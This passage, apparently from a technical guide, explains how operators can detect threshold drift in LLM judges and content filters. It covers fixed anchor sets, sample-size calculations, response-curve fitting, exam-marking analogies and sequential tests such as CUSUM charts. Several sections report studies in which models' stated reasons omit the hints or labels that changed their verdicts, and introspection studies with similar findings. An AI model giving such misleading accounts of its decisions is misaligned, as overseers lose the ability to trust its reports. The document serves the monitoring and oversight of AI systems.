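Operators often have to judge whether a figure is normal by comparing it with a recent one. Suppose a threshold starts at 1.5 and falls by 0.01 a week, and take a case exactly at the old line. With $\sigma = 1$ in the response curve, which means that the judge's evidence varies a lot from try to try, the chance of a flag changes as follows:

| Time since the start | Threshold | Chance of a flag | Change from the month before | Change from the start |
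|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 50.0% | | |
| 1 month | 1.46 | 51.7% | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 6 months | 1.24 | 60.3% | 1.7 points | 10.3 points |
| 12 months | 0.98 | 69.8% | 1.5 points | 19.8 points |

An alarm set to go off when the rate moves by 5 points in a month would never sound. Sampling noise makes the monthly change even harder to see. To detect a change of 1.7 points 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the operator would need about 13,000 tries in each month. To detect the difference between the start and the end of the year with the same reliability, the operator would need only about 90 tries at each end.

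A longer baseline helps a little. If the operator compares the twelfth month with the average of the twelve months before it, the difference is 10 to 11 points, about half the real shift.

Slow drift is much easier to see in a consistent judge. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the same fall in the threshold changes the case's flag rate by 5.7 points in the first month and 46 points over the year. A sudden shift also shows up, but perhaps in only one monthly comparison. If the threshold fell by 0.52 in a single week, the next comparison would show a jump of about 20 points. The following month would look normal because the new level would have become the baseline, so an operator who explained away the first alarm would not get a second.

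### Labels that shift with the system

A spot check compares the system's verdicts with reviewers' labels, so it misses any shift in standard that the reviewers share. If the comment filter's threshold falls from 1.5 to 1.0, its precision by the original standard falls from 53% to 37%. But reviewers whose standard has also become stricter may uphold as many of its flags as before.

Sometimes the labels come from a model. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a deployed system that uses a model's video labels both to train the models that enforce the rules and to measure how common violations are. If the labelling model's threshold moved, the enforcement models and the prevalence figures could move with it and still agree. As safeguards, people decide the cases where the model is unsure and check samples of the labels that the system accepts automatically,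 and successful appeals correct some labels. But these checks work only as well as the standard those people apply.

Checking with a different model may help less than expected. In the compliance test by Kapetanovic and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label to 66% of the messages that the older classifier had misjudged, without seeing the old labels. These messages were probably harder than most, since one classifier had already failed on them. Still, agreement between two models is weak evidence that either still applies the original standard.

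Human reviewers can also shift towards the automated verdicts they see. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers looked for faults in AI-generated product ads while AI judges' findings were visible. One reviewer marked 59% of scenes, close to the other reviewers' 64% on the ads they shared. When this reviewer and a newcomer later reviewed 60 ads with the findings hidden, the newcomer marked far more scenes. The findings seem to have brought this reviewer's standard into line with the others', but the evidence is weak because it comes from one person.

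The reviewers accepted 75% of the judge's findings about the product. Only 46% of its product findings were correct when checked against labels from people who hadn't seen its output. Some of that gap may come from reviewers trusting the judge too much, but nobody labelled the main round blind, so the size of that effect is unknown. The reviewers didn't simply copy the judge, though, since they found most of the script problems themselves.

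Hiding the filter's verdicts from reviewers removes this influence, but the caseload can still shift their judgments. Reviewers who see the same stream as the filter may drift as violations become rarer, as the students in the dot experiments did, even if they try to be consistent. If they drift in the opposite direction from the filter, disagreements will increase and the operator will know that something has changed, but not whether it was the filter or the reviewers.

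### Explanations that still sound right

Many LLM judges give a reason with each verdict, but an operator who reads these reasons may still miss a shift, partly because each reason concerns a single verdict. Even a perfectly accurate account of the standard a model applies today does not show what standard it applied a year ago, and the model usually has no record of that.

A model's stated reasons can also omit what changed its current verdict. When Yao and colleagues relabelled the precedents for the Steam refund as approvals, DeepSeek approved the request. It explained that, "as in similar past cases", the missing co-op mode was valid grounds for a discretionary refund under the policy. This explanation mentions the precedents and cites the right rule, but it does not indicate that the model would have refused if the same precedents had been labelled as refusals.

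The recorded precedents had a large effect across the whole experiment, but a check for reasons that quoted details found only in those precedents flagged just 48 of 2,340 decisions. The check would miss general phrases such as "similar past cases", so it doesn't measure how often the model mentioned the precedents at all. The prompt also asked for one sentence citing the criteria, which encouraged the model to explain its decisions by the rules.

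*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap more directly. Six LLM judges chose the better of two texts and gave a brief reason. The researchers added irrelevant labels, such as whether a text dated from 1950 or 2025, and swapped them between the two texts. On average, the swap shifted verdicts by about 18 percentage points for factual answers and 23 for creative writing. The judges' reasons mentioned the labels 10% of the time for factual answers and 2% for creative writing.

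These averages somewhat exaggerate the problem, because a judge wouldn't be expected to mention a label that didn't affect its verdict. But that doesn't easily explain some individual results. The date labels shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices between creative texts by 71 points, yet its reasons never mentioned them. Qwen3-235B showed the opposite mismatch on factual answers, where it mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons but its choices barely changed. So a reason that mentions an influence is not good evidence that the influence mattered.

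That study used older models, and it used labels on a text rather than past cases. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an experiment that comes closer to past cases, with prompts containing example questions whose correct answer was always listed first. Models picked up the pattern and tended to choose the first option, but they generally gave other reasons for their choices. Newer reasoning models can also be influenced. In *Lie to Me* (2026), planted hints changed 20% to 45% of answers on average, depending on the model.

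*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that reading a model's explanation generally helps others predict what it will do on related cases. For frontier models, only about 7% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong. But explanations helped most on medical data and least on moral dilemmas, and content moderation is probably closer to the moral dilemmas.

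*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For one type of hint, up to 72% of the explanations that failed a standard faithfulness test passed one of the paper's alternative tests. But when the hint was in the metadata, nearly all such explanations still failed, with one exception.

It may be possible to train models to report their own standards. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews work in which researchers trained two models to weigh the features of a choice in arbitrary ways, then asked them how much weight they gave each feature. The reports correlated at about 0.5 with the real weights, and further training raised this to about 0.75. It is unclear whether the models were monitoring their decisions or recalling a learned fact about themselves. If they were recalling a fact, their reports could go out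 of date when new precedents or a longer context shifted the threshold.

Training may also move the threshold before the model can report it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that models learned to make decisions long before they could report faithfully on how they made them, and that the ability to report then appeared quite suddenly.

Asking a model whether something has changed seems even less promising. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) altered the internal computation of eight open-weight models and asked them to report on it. The reports carried no information about the changes. One model gave the same answer, that nothing had changed, on all 94 altered trials and all 96 unaltered ones. In two of the models, stated confidence weakly predicted whether the report was correct.

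Explanations can still help if the operator has something to compare them with. People in choice-blindness experiments readily give reasons for choices they didn't make. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that researchers could show this only because they had recorded the original choice separately. Similarly, an operator who has kept last year's verdict on a comment, along with the reason given for it, can ask for a new verdict and compare the two reasons, although a change in the verdict would already reveal the shift.

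### Clear cases and missing comparisons

A small shift in the threshold hardly changes the filter's decisions on clear cases, as the response curve shows, and a test suite's overall accuracy can stay the same even if the suite includes some borderline cases. Suppose an operator tests the filter on 1,000 comments, of which 950 are clear cases with scores of 0 or 3 and 50 are borderline cases with scores of 1.5. Half of the borderline cases are labelled as violations. With $\sigma = 0.3$ and a threshold of 1.5, the filter gets all the clear cases and half of the borderline ones right, so its accuracy is 97.5%.

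If the threshold falls to 1.2, the filter catches more of the borderline violations but wrongly flags an equal number of additional acceptable comments, so accuracy stays at 97.5%. The threshold would have to fall by one point before the filter flagged 5% of the acceptable comments at 0.

*The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreements among Reddit moderators, warns that treating disputed cases like straightforward ones can hide a system's weaknesses. Adding disputed cases can improve the suite, but a comment that divides human moderators may be far from a particular model's threshold and therefore reveal little about small shifts. In Temkit's experiment, models gave the same answer on every try to 79% of the items he had classed as ambiguous. The operator can find suitable cases by running the model several times on each and keeping those that get mixed verdicts.

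Decisions on clear cases can shift too, and some clear cases may be more exposed than others. In Yao and colleagues' test with precedents from a different request, DeepSeek's decisions did not visibly shift on cases it always denied. On cases it always approved, switching the recorded decisions to approvals raised the approval rate by an estimated 9.8 points, though the interval just includes zero. A test suite of only obvious violations could therefore miss a shift that a suite of obviously acceptable comments would show.

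A shift is also hard to notice in live traffic because the system usually decides each case only once. Someone whose comment the filter removes in October doesn't know that it would have stayed up in May. An appeal may not reveal the shift, because the reviewer will check whether the comment breaks the rule, not whether the filter used to pass it. Copied text is an exception. If people keep reposting the same joke and the filter starts to remove it, the operator can compare the decisions before and after, and users may well point out the change.

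Rerunning old cases is a more deliberate check, but a system's memory can spoil the test. If the store still holds the comment from May, the software will probably retrieve that earlier record, including the old verdict, as the closest precedent when the comment is run again. The model may then repeat the old verdict even though it would now decide a new comment of the same kind differently.

### Deployed systems

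None of the studies described so far documents a deployed system whose threshold moved because of the cases it had processed. Most are controlled experiments, simulations or tests on historical data. The lack of reports is weak evidence that such drift is rare, because a convincing report would be difficult to produce. The operator would need earlier verdicts on a fixed set of cases and a record of what had built up in the context, memory or training data, and would have to show that the supplier had not changed the model in the meantime. Updates are common and can move the threshold a long way by themselves, so they are a natural explanation for any change that someone notices.

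Researchers have also done little to test for gradual effects in some areas. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, found no security benchmark that covers threats which build up across sessions. Auditing live outputs would not easily fill this gap if the affected cases were rare. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested detectors for hidden manipulation in model outputs and found that, unless false alarms are extremely rare, the detectors either flag too many harmless cases for auditors to handle or miss the few that matter. Threshold drift is a different problem, but an auditor looking for a few shifted verdicts among thousands of ordinary ones would face the same trade-off.

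If 20 deployed systems had drifted, and each operator had a 1% chance of noticing, tracing the cause to past cases and publishing the result, there would still be an 82% chance of no published report. If no system had drifted, there would be no true report either, so the lack of reports does little to show which is the case. It also doesn't support the idea that drift is widespread and hidden.

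## Building a fixed reference and measuring the shift against it

To find out whether the comment filter's threshold has moved, an operator needs unchanged comments and verdicts on them from before the suspected shift. An anchor set provides both. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, explains that this works for LLM judges because a change in the product alters the items that arrive each day but not the judge's scores on old items that people have labelled. If those scores change by more than chance, the judge has changed.

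### Choosing the cases and freezing the labels

The best time to collect anchors is before deployment, when the system's verdicts haven't yet influenced which comments people look at or how they label them. The operator draws real comments, keeps them out of everything the system learns from or calibrates on, and has several people label each one independently, without seeing the filter's verdict. The operator should store the labels with the exact wording of the rule at the time and each person's vote, so a later reader can tell a unanimous label from a narrow one.

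The cases used to teach a system its standard shouldn't also be used to measure whether that standard has shifted. NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, uses 200 sample responses per test question to pick the examples that train and qualify its markers. The equivalent for a language model is a set of labelled examples in the prompt. These would make poor anchors because the model can read the right answers.

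A random sample contains mostly clear cases, so the operator has to add borderline ones. Some anchors should also lie further from the threshold, at regular steps on both sides. With $\sigma = 0.3$, a comment at 1.5 gets flagged almost every time whether the threshold has fallen to 0.7 or to 0.5. Anchors at 0.6 and 0.9 would be flagged at noticeably different rates under those two thresholds.

The set also needs groups, or strata, for different types of comment, such as insults, threats and coded abuse. Suppose the threshold shifts only for coded abuse, which makes up a tenth of the anchors, and the flag rate there rises by 8 percentage points. The overall rate then rises by only 0.8 points, and detecting that takes about 100 times as many decisions as detecting 8 points. Li's method pools all topics, and he acknowledges that this makes it less able to detect a change confined to one of them.

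### How many decisions the comparison needs

Suppose the threshold falls by 0.2 and the operator compares the anchors' flag rate in two periods. With a two-sided 5% test, the number of decisions needed in each period for an 80% chance of detecting the shift is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the flag rates before and after. The answer depends heavily on where the anchors lie:

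| Position of the anchors | $\sigma$ | Flag rate before | Flag rate after | Decisions per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the line | 1 | 50% | 58% | about 620 |
| Two units below the line | 1 | 2.3% | 3.6% | about 2,570 |
| At the line | 0.3 | 50% | 75% | about 60 |

Detecting the same shift takes four times as many decisions when the anchors are two units below the threshold. It takes far fewer when the judge is more consistent, provided the anchors are close to its threshold. The operator can also reduce later work by measuring the baseline thoroughly once. If the operator knows the first flag rate almost exactly, each later period at $\sigma = 1$ requires only about 310 decisions.

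These 620 decisions could come from 62 comments decided ten times each. That would measure the shift well for those 62 comments, but they may not represent the rest. Repetition is also useless if the model always gives the same answer to the same text. In that case, the verdict changes only for comments between the old and new thresholds, so the operator needs many different comments near the threshold.

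Li's experiments show what a small anchor budget costs. He simulated streams of 1,200 items in which a different Gemini model replaced the original judge after item 300. On one of his two datasets, the new judge's average scores were higher on four of five criteria, by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors and one anchor decision per 20 live items, the monitor detected the change in 4 of 60 streams on each dataset. With 200 anchors and one decision per five items, it detected the change in all 60 streams on one dataset and 50 on the other. The smaller budget allowed only about 45 anchor decisions after the change, compared with 180 for the larger one. (His monitor checks for a shift after every anchor decision, which requires different statistics from a single comparison between two periods.)

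### Three states of the same system

Li re-scores anchors in separate calls, outside the stream of live items. This detects a change in the model or its scoring prompt, but if a live comment arrives with 20 earlier comments in the context and three retrieved precedents, an anchor decided in an empty context says little about how the filter treats it. To cover all the routes, the operator can decide the same anchors in three states. Here is a made-up result for anchors at 1.5, with $\sigma = 0.3$:

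| State of the system | Flag rate | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original snapshot, with empty context and memory | 50% | 1.50 |
| Current weights, with empty context and memory | 57% | 1.45 |
| Current weights, with live context and memory | 84% | 1.20 |

The first two rows differ only in the weights, so retraining or a supplier's update has lowered the threshold by 0.05. The last two differ only in context and memory, which lower it by another 0.25. A test that always used a clean context would have detected only the 0.05 shift.

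Part of that 0.25 may have been present at launch. Judging comments alongside others can shift a model's verdicts immediately, as it did for Gemma-4 in the batch experiments. The operator therefore also needs a run with live context and memory soon after launch. If that run gave a threshold of 1.40, context and memory already accounted for 0.10 at the start, and their effect has since grown by 0.15. The threshold for live comments would then have fallen by 0.20, from 1.40 to 1.20.

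The split is imperfect because new weights can make a model react more strongly to the same precedents. Running the original snapshot with the current context and memory would show how much of the 0.15 depends on the new weights.

If the system also recalibrates its cut-off, the operator should save the raw scores from each run and apply both the old and current cut-offs to them. This separates the effect of the calibration layer without calling the model again.

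To see how the system judges an anchor in its live state, the operator can copy a session partway through, put the anchor where the next live comment would go, record the verdict and delete the copy. In a batch system, the anchor replaces one comment in a copy of a real batch. In either case, the copy must not be able to write to the real memory. The operator should test anchors in many sessions and positions, because the system could be unusually strict or lenient in any one context.

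An operator who runs an open-weight model can keep the original snapshot, but a supplier may withdraw an old version of a hosted model. Saved verdicts from the first weeks are then the only baseline, so operators have reason to collect plenty of them while the original model is still available.

### Estimating the shift

A difference in flag rates shows that something has moved, but the size of the difference depends on where the anchors lie. Fitting the response curve puts all the anchors on one scale. Suppose the threshold falls from 1.5 to 1.35 while $\sigma$ stays at 0.3. The last column shows what would happen if the threshold stayed at 1.5 and the filter instead became twice as erratic:

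| Anchor's position | Flag rate at the start | After the threshold falls to 1.35 | After $\sigma$ doubles to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% | 7% | 16% |
| 1.2 | 16% | 31% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 69% | 50% |
| 1.8 | 84% | 93% | 69% |
| 2.1 | 98% | 99% | 84% |

When the threshold falls, flag rates rise by 2 to 19 percentage points depending on the anchor, but $z$ of the flag rate rises by 0.5 for every anchor. Multiplying that 0.5 by $\sigma$ gives the shift of 0.15. When the filter becomes more erratic, flag rates rise for anchors below the threshold and fall for anchors above it. The flag rate for the anchor at 1.2 goes from 16% to 31% in both cases, so the set needs anchors on both sides of the threshold to tell the two changes apart.

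If an LLM judge returns only verdicts, the operator can place each anchor by its initial flag rate, so that a comment flagged 84% of the time lies one $\sigma$ above the line. The estimated shift is then in units of $\sigma$. Anchors that the judge always or never flags have no exact position on this scale, so it is better to fit one curve to all the verdicts than to convert each anchor's rate separately.

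Research on examination marking uses nearly the same model. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, simulate two-category marking with the curve

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.7\,a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the quality of a student's answer, $b$ is the point at which the marker gives the higher score half the time, and $a$ sets the steepness. The factor 1.7 makes this curve almost match the cumulative bell curve, so $b$ corresponds to the threshold and $a$ to $1/\sigma$. To simulate a change in strictness, they keep each answer's $\theta$ fixed and change $b$.

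Another option is to compute $c$ and $d'$ from the anchors' reference labels, but even on fixed cases the equal-spread formulas can suggest a false change in skill. In the baggage experiment by Sterchi and colleagues, the screeners who became readier to report a threat changed as follows:

| Prohibited items | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $d_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known from training | 79% to 90% | 9% to 25% | 2.25 to 2.01 | 2.03 to 2.08 |
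| New to the screeners | 58% to 71% | 9% to 25% | 1.63 to 1.27 | 1.28 to 1.19 |

Both drops in $d'$ were statistically significant, while neither change in $d_a$ was. This second measure allows for unequal spreads:

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\;[\,z(H) - s\,z(F)\,]$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation for harmless bags divided by the standard deviation for bags with prohibited items. The researchers set this ratio at 0.6, based on earlier studies. Eye-tracking showed that the screeners looked at the hidden items about equally often under both instructions, which supports the view that only their decisions had changed. The table leaves out ten of the 31 screeners because they hardly changed how often they reported a threat.

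The criterion is affected too. From the average rates above, $c$ fell by 0.57 for known items and 0.51 for new ones, although the harmless bags were the same. The false-alarm rate alone, as $-z(F)$, gives a single figure, a fall of 0.67. For a filter with enough acceptable anchors, this is a useful check on $c$ because it doesn't depend on how widely the violating comments vary.

An operator can also estimate $s$ instead of assuming it. If the filter returns scores, the operator can apply several cut-offs to the same anchors, compute the hit and false-alarm rates at each, and plot $z(H)$ against $z(F)$. The slope of the resulting line is $s$. Sterchi and colleagues did this with confidence ratings from 122 screeners. They caution that the slope can differ between tasks and probably approaches 1 when targets are hard to detect, and they recommend reporting $d_a$ alongside $d'$.

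### Marking the same scripts again

Examination boards have long compared markers with fixed references. In England, most boards that mark on screen use real answers called "seeds" as the reference. Senior examiners agree a definitive mark and a tolerance for each seed before marking starts, according to Ofqual's *Exam marking: how technology is improving the quality of marking* (2018). Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) reports that examiners don't know which answers are seeds, and that seeds typically make up about 5% of their work. Examiners who stray too far from the definitive marks may have to stop marking until they have been retrained, as *How GCSE and A Level marking works* explains.

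Seeds are used to compare each examiner's marking with an agreed mark. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US testing programme, compares marking across years by giving current markers a pool of answers from an earlier assessment. In 2020, for example, markers re-scored reading answers that nine-year-olds had written in 2012, according to NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*. The old answers appear in the system that the markers use for their current work, on the same principle as having an AI system decide anchor cases in its live state.

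NCES says that agreement across years should be close to the agreement between two markers in the earlier year. For a complex essay marked on six points, 60% exact agreement is acceptable, whereas agreement on a simple mathematics answer should be near 100%. A filter needs the same kind of baseline for its borderline comments.

The way people choose old cases for re-marking can also produce a false shift. Donoghue and Sgammato give an extreme example in which every answer gets either a 1 or a 2 on the second marking, with equal probability, whatever it got the first time. If 90% of the chosen answers originally scored 2, the average falls by 0.4 and the new markers look stricter. If 80% originally scored 1, the average rises by 0.3 and they look more lenient.

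The same thing would happen with anchors chosen by a single verdict. Suppose an operator picks 100 comments that lie exactly at the line and that the filter happened to flag. On the next run the filter will flag about 50 of them, and the threshold will seem to have risen.

The standard statistics don't correct for this. NCES's *t statistics* describes a rule under which markers stop work if the average change in score, divided by its standard error, is outside ±1.5. In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, this type of test raised far too many false alarms when the sample had equal numbers of answers at each original score, unless those scores were equally common to begin with. It worked properly when the sample had the same mix of scores as the original assessment. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, found that exact agreement can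 mislead in the same way.

A better comparison uses a second marking from the original occasion. Among answers that first scored 2, for instance, the analyst compares the second scores markers gave at the time with the scores markers give now. This method raised false alarms in about 2% of simulated comparisons where nothing had changed. For the filter, the analyst would use one set of runs to choose the anchors and a fresh set to measure their starting flag rates.

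Drift was small in at least one large programme. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay marking became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect was less than one point on tests with score ranges of hundreds of points. Opposite shifts may partly cancel in a student's total, but a filter gives a single verdict, so a shift that affects only insults has its full effect on every insult near the threshold.

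### When test cases change the line

Airports test their baggage screeners with threat image projection, which adds an image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. The system is also meant to change the performance it measures. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that it is used to make threats less rare, which should counter the low-prevalence effect, and to tell screeners how well they are doing.

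The test measures only the hit rate, and at many airports a screener whose hit rate is too low must retrain. But a screener can raise the hit rate by flagging more bags, as the screeners in Sterchi and colleagues' experiment did. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can tell whether a rising score reflects better detection or a lower threshold.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether inserted targets could make screening more accurate. In a laboratory version of breast screening, 4% of ordinary images contained a target. Under the usual protocol, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. Under the new protocol, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images, which always contained a target and came with feedback. The extra images raised the overall prevalence to 44%.

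The criterion became more liberal, but $d'$ did not convincingly increase. With realistic tumour-like shapes, hits and false alarms both increased. Only about 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment, and the two protocols also combined people's answers differently, so we can't attribute the shift to prevalence and feedback alone. Still, the shift is consistent with other research on inserted targets. The researchers decided not to recommend a clinical trial.

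Inserting anchors into a filter's live stream could cause a similar shift. If 1% of live comments are violations, and one comment in 20 is an anchor with an even chance of being a violation, the share of violations in the stream rises to about 3.5%. A filter that judges comments against recent ones, or recalibrates to them, may then move its threshold because of the test. Running the anchors through temporary copies of the filter avoids this, as long as their scores and verdicts also stay out of calibration and training.

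A team can't copy its human reviewers, so anything they read may influence their later decisions. The team can limit the effect by keeping the share of test comments small, making their mix resemble the live stream and not giving feedback on them. This makes measurement slower, since a realistic mix contains few borderline cases.

If a team wants to move the threshold, for instance by adding clearly violating comments after a quiet month, it should treat those comments as an intervention and measure their effect with other anchors.

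### Recognised anchors and disputed labels

A reference stops working if the decider recognises it. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected threat images and concluded that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected into bags. Screeners who learn to spot such images could score well without finding real threats any more often.

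Old comments can look out of place if they mention last year's events or lack the metadata that live comments carry. The operator should give them plausible dates and format them like live comments. Before each run, the operator should also clear the anchors and close copies of them from the memory used in the test. It also helps to keep a reserve of anchors that the system has never processed. If the reserve shows a larger shift than comparable anchors in regular use, the regular ones have probably leaked into the memory or the training data.

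The operator can measure the size of a shift without settling disputed labels, because fitting the response curve requires only the filter's flag rates. A comment that divides the reviewers five to four can therefore still be an excellent anchor. Labels do matter for judging whether the new threshold is better or worse, and for computing $d'$ and $c$. There, the operator can repeat the calculation without the disputed cases and see whether the answer changes.

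*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) handles disagreement differently. Each week, at least three people label a new sample with the same strata, and the judge passes if its result falls within a band based on theirs. The band widens when people disagree more, so that the judge isn't penalised for a week of hard cases. This check covers new kinds of cases, which an old anchor set can't, but because the labels are new each week, it would miss a shift that the judge and the human raters shared. It is also most lenient on borderline cases, where a shifted threshold has the most effect. A fixed anchor set fills both gaps, so an operator has reason to use the two together.

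### Revising the standard and replacing anchors

Reference labels can also become outdated. Li notes that if the meaning of a rule changes, the judge may disagree with its old labels for good reason. When the operator deliberately revises the rule, reviewers should relabel the anchors under the new wording, and the operator should keep both sets of labels. Running the current model with both wordings on the same day shows how far the revision itself moves the threshold. The operator then measures later shifts from the new threshold.

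The anchors that the revision shouldn't affect are especially useful because they can reveal unintended changes. For example, a new rule against insults between friends might also make the filter flag more jokes about the weather.

Every anchor set eventually needs replacing, because the way people write changes or some of the anchors leak. If the operator swaps one set for another, a change in the flag rate could come from the new comments or from a new threshold. The operator should therefore run both sets through the filter during an overlap period, with the filter in the same state for each. The total shift is the shift measured on the old set up to the overlap plus the shift measured on the new set since then.

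Each replacement of the anchor set adds some error. With 620 decisions per period on cases at the threshold and $\sigma = 1$, one estimate of the shift has a standard error of about 0.07. Over a chain of five sets, the standard error grows to about 0.16, nearly as large as the shift of 0.2 that the operator wanted to detect. The operator can reduce this error by collecting extra decisions during the overlap, replacing only a few anchors at a time, and keeping a core of anchors that never changes.

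If the original snapshot still runs, the operator can test it on the new anchors to see how it would have decided them at the start, instead of adding up the intermediate shifts. This works only for the clean state, unless the operator also saved the context and memory from the first weeks.

The reviewers who label the new anchors may have changed their standard since they labelled the first set. The operator can check for this with the examiners' method, by mixing some of the original comments into the new batch with the old labels hidden. If the reviewers now call more of the original comments violations, their standard has become stricter, and the operator can correct for the difference or have the comments labelled again.

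## Deciding when a measured shift is real and what caused it

Anchor results vary by chance, so an operator who checks them every week needs a rule for when a difference is large enough to act on. An ordinary significance test is a poor choice because its error rate holds only for a single look at the data. After an alarm, the operator has to find out what shifted the threshold, since a supplier's update and a memory full of old verdicts need different fixes.

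### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time, provided the operator runs it once on a planned amount of data. If the operator instead adds a batch of anchor decisions each week and tests everything collected so far, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five weeks, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% as testing continues. The chance grows because the measured flag rate varies randomly around its true value, and each test is another opportunity for it to cross the limit. If the operator tests only each week's new decisions, the chance reaches 93% within a year.

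Li measured this error with a rolling z-test, which he describes as standard industry practice. After every anchor decision, the test compares the recent gap between the judge's scores and the human labels with the original gap. In streams of 1,200 items where the judge never changed, it raised a false alarm 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on the other. When the judge did change, at item 300, the test apparently raised an alarm in every stream. But on the first dataset, 16 of the 60 alarms came before the change, so an operator who investigated them would have been looking for the cause of a shift that hadn't happened.

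Dividing the 5% by the number of planned tests would control the error, but the operator would have to know when monitoring will end, and each test would become much less sensitive. Methods built for continuous checking add up the evidence over time instead.

### Cumulative-sum charts

The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of how far results exceed the baseline:

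$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + x_n - k), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

Here $x_n$ is the latest result, in standard deviations above the baseline. The chart raises an alarm when $S_n$ exceeds a limit $h$. Subtracting the allowance $k$ each time keeps small chance excesses from accumulating. $S_n$ can't go below zero, so a long period without a rise doesn't create a deficit that would delay a later alarm. A second chart with the signs reversed detects falls.

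In *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends setting $k$ to half the shift that the operator most wants to detect. A larger $h$ reduces false alarms but slows detection.

Suppose the operator decides 100 anchors at the line each week. The baseline flag rate is 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the operator chooses $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$:

| Week | Flag rate | $x_n$ | $S_n$ |
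|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 53% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 49% | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 56% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 55% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 58% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 54% | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 57% | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 56% | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 59% | 1.8 | 5.5 |

No single week would fail a two-sided 5% test, but the sum passes 5 in week 10. The sum was last at zero in week 3, which suggests that the shift began around week 4. The average flag rate since then is 56.4%. With $\sigma = 1$, that corresponds to a fall in the threshold of about 0.16, from 1.5 to 1.34. This estimate of the fall is probably a little high, because an alarm is more likely after a run of results that are high by chance. New anchor decisions would give a less biased estimate.

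The usual measure of such a chart is its average run length, the average number of results before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* and tables from the software company SAS give these values for two-sided charts:

| True rise in the weekly flag rate | Alarm on any one result beyond 3 standard deviations | CUSUM, $k = 0.5$, $h = 5$ | CUSUM, $k = 0.25$, $h = 8$ |
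|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 368 |
| 2.5 points | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 5 points | 44 | 10 | 11 |
| 10 points | 6.3 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 15 points | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

The CUSUM charts find small lasting shifts several times faster than the single-result rule, which is better only for very large ones. Many operators could reasonably run both. False alarms are 465 weeks apart on average, but the gaps vary a lot, and the chance of one in the first year is roughly 10%.

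These figures assume that one week's result doesn't help predict the next. Bourazas gives an example in which a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring results cuts the average run length from 200 to 38 when nothing has changed. Results from anchors decided with live memory could easily be correlated, since an unusual set of precedents may stay in the store for weeks. The usual remedy is to predict each result from the one before and chart only the prediction errors. But this also shrinks a lasting shift relative to the noise, by about 40% in this example, so the operator may prefer to raise $h$ instead.

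### Evidence as betting wealth

An e-process measures evidence as the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that the judge has changed. Suppose she starts with 1 unit and, before each anchor decision, stakes 20% of her wealth on a flag at even odds. A flag multiplies her wealth by 1.2 and a pass by 0.8. If the judge still flags these anchors half the time, the average multiplier is 1, and no betting strategy gives her an expected profit. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the flag rate has risen.

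Ville's inequality, from 1939, measures the strength of that evidence. If the game is fair or unfavourable, the probability that her wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. To see why, imagine 1,000 gamblers who each start with 1 unit and stop on reaching 20. A fair game can't raise their expected total above the 1,000 units they started with, so on average at most 50 of them can reach 20.

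The bound covers the gambler's whole history, so the operator can check the results after every decision and stop at any time. Each stake can depend on all earlier results, but the gambler has to choose it before the next result.

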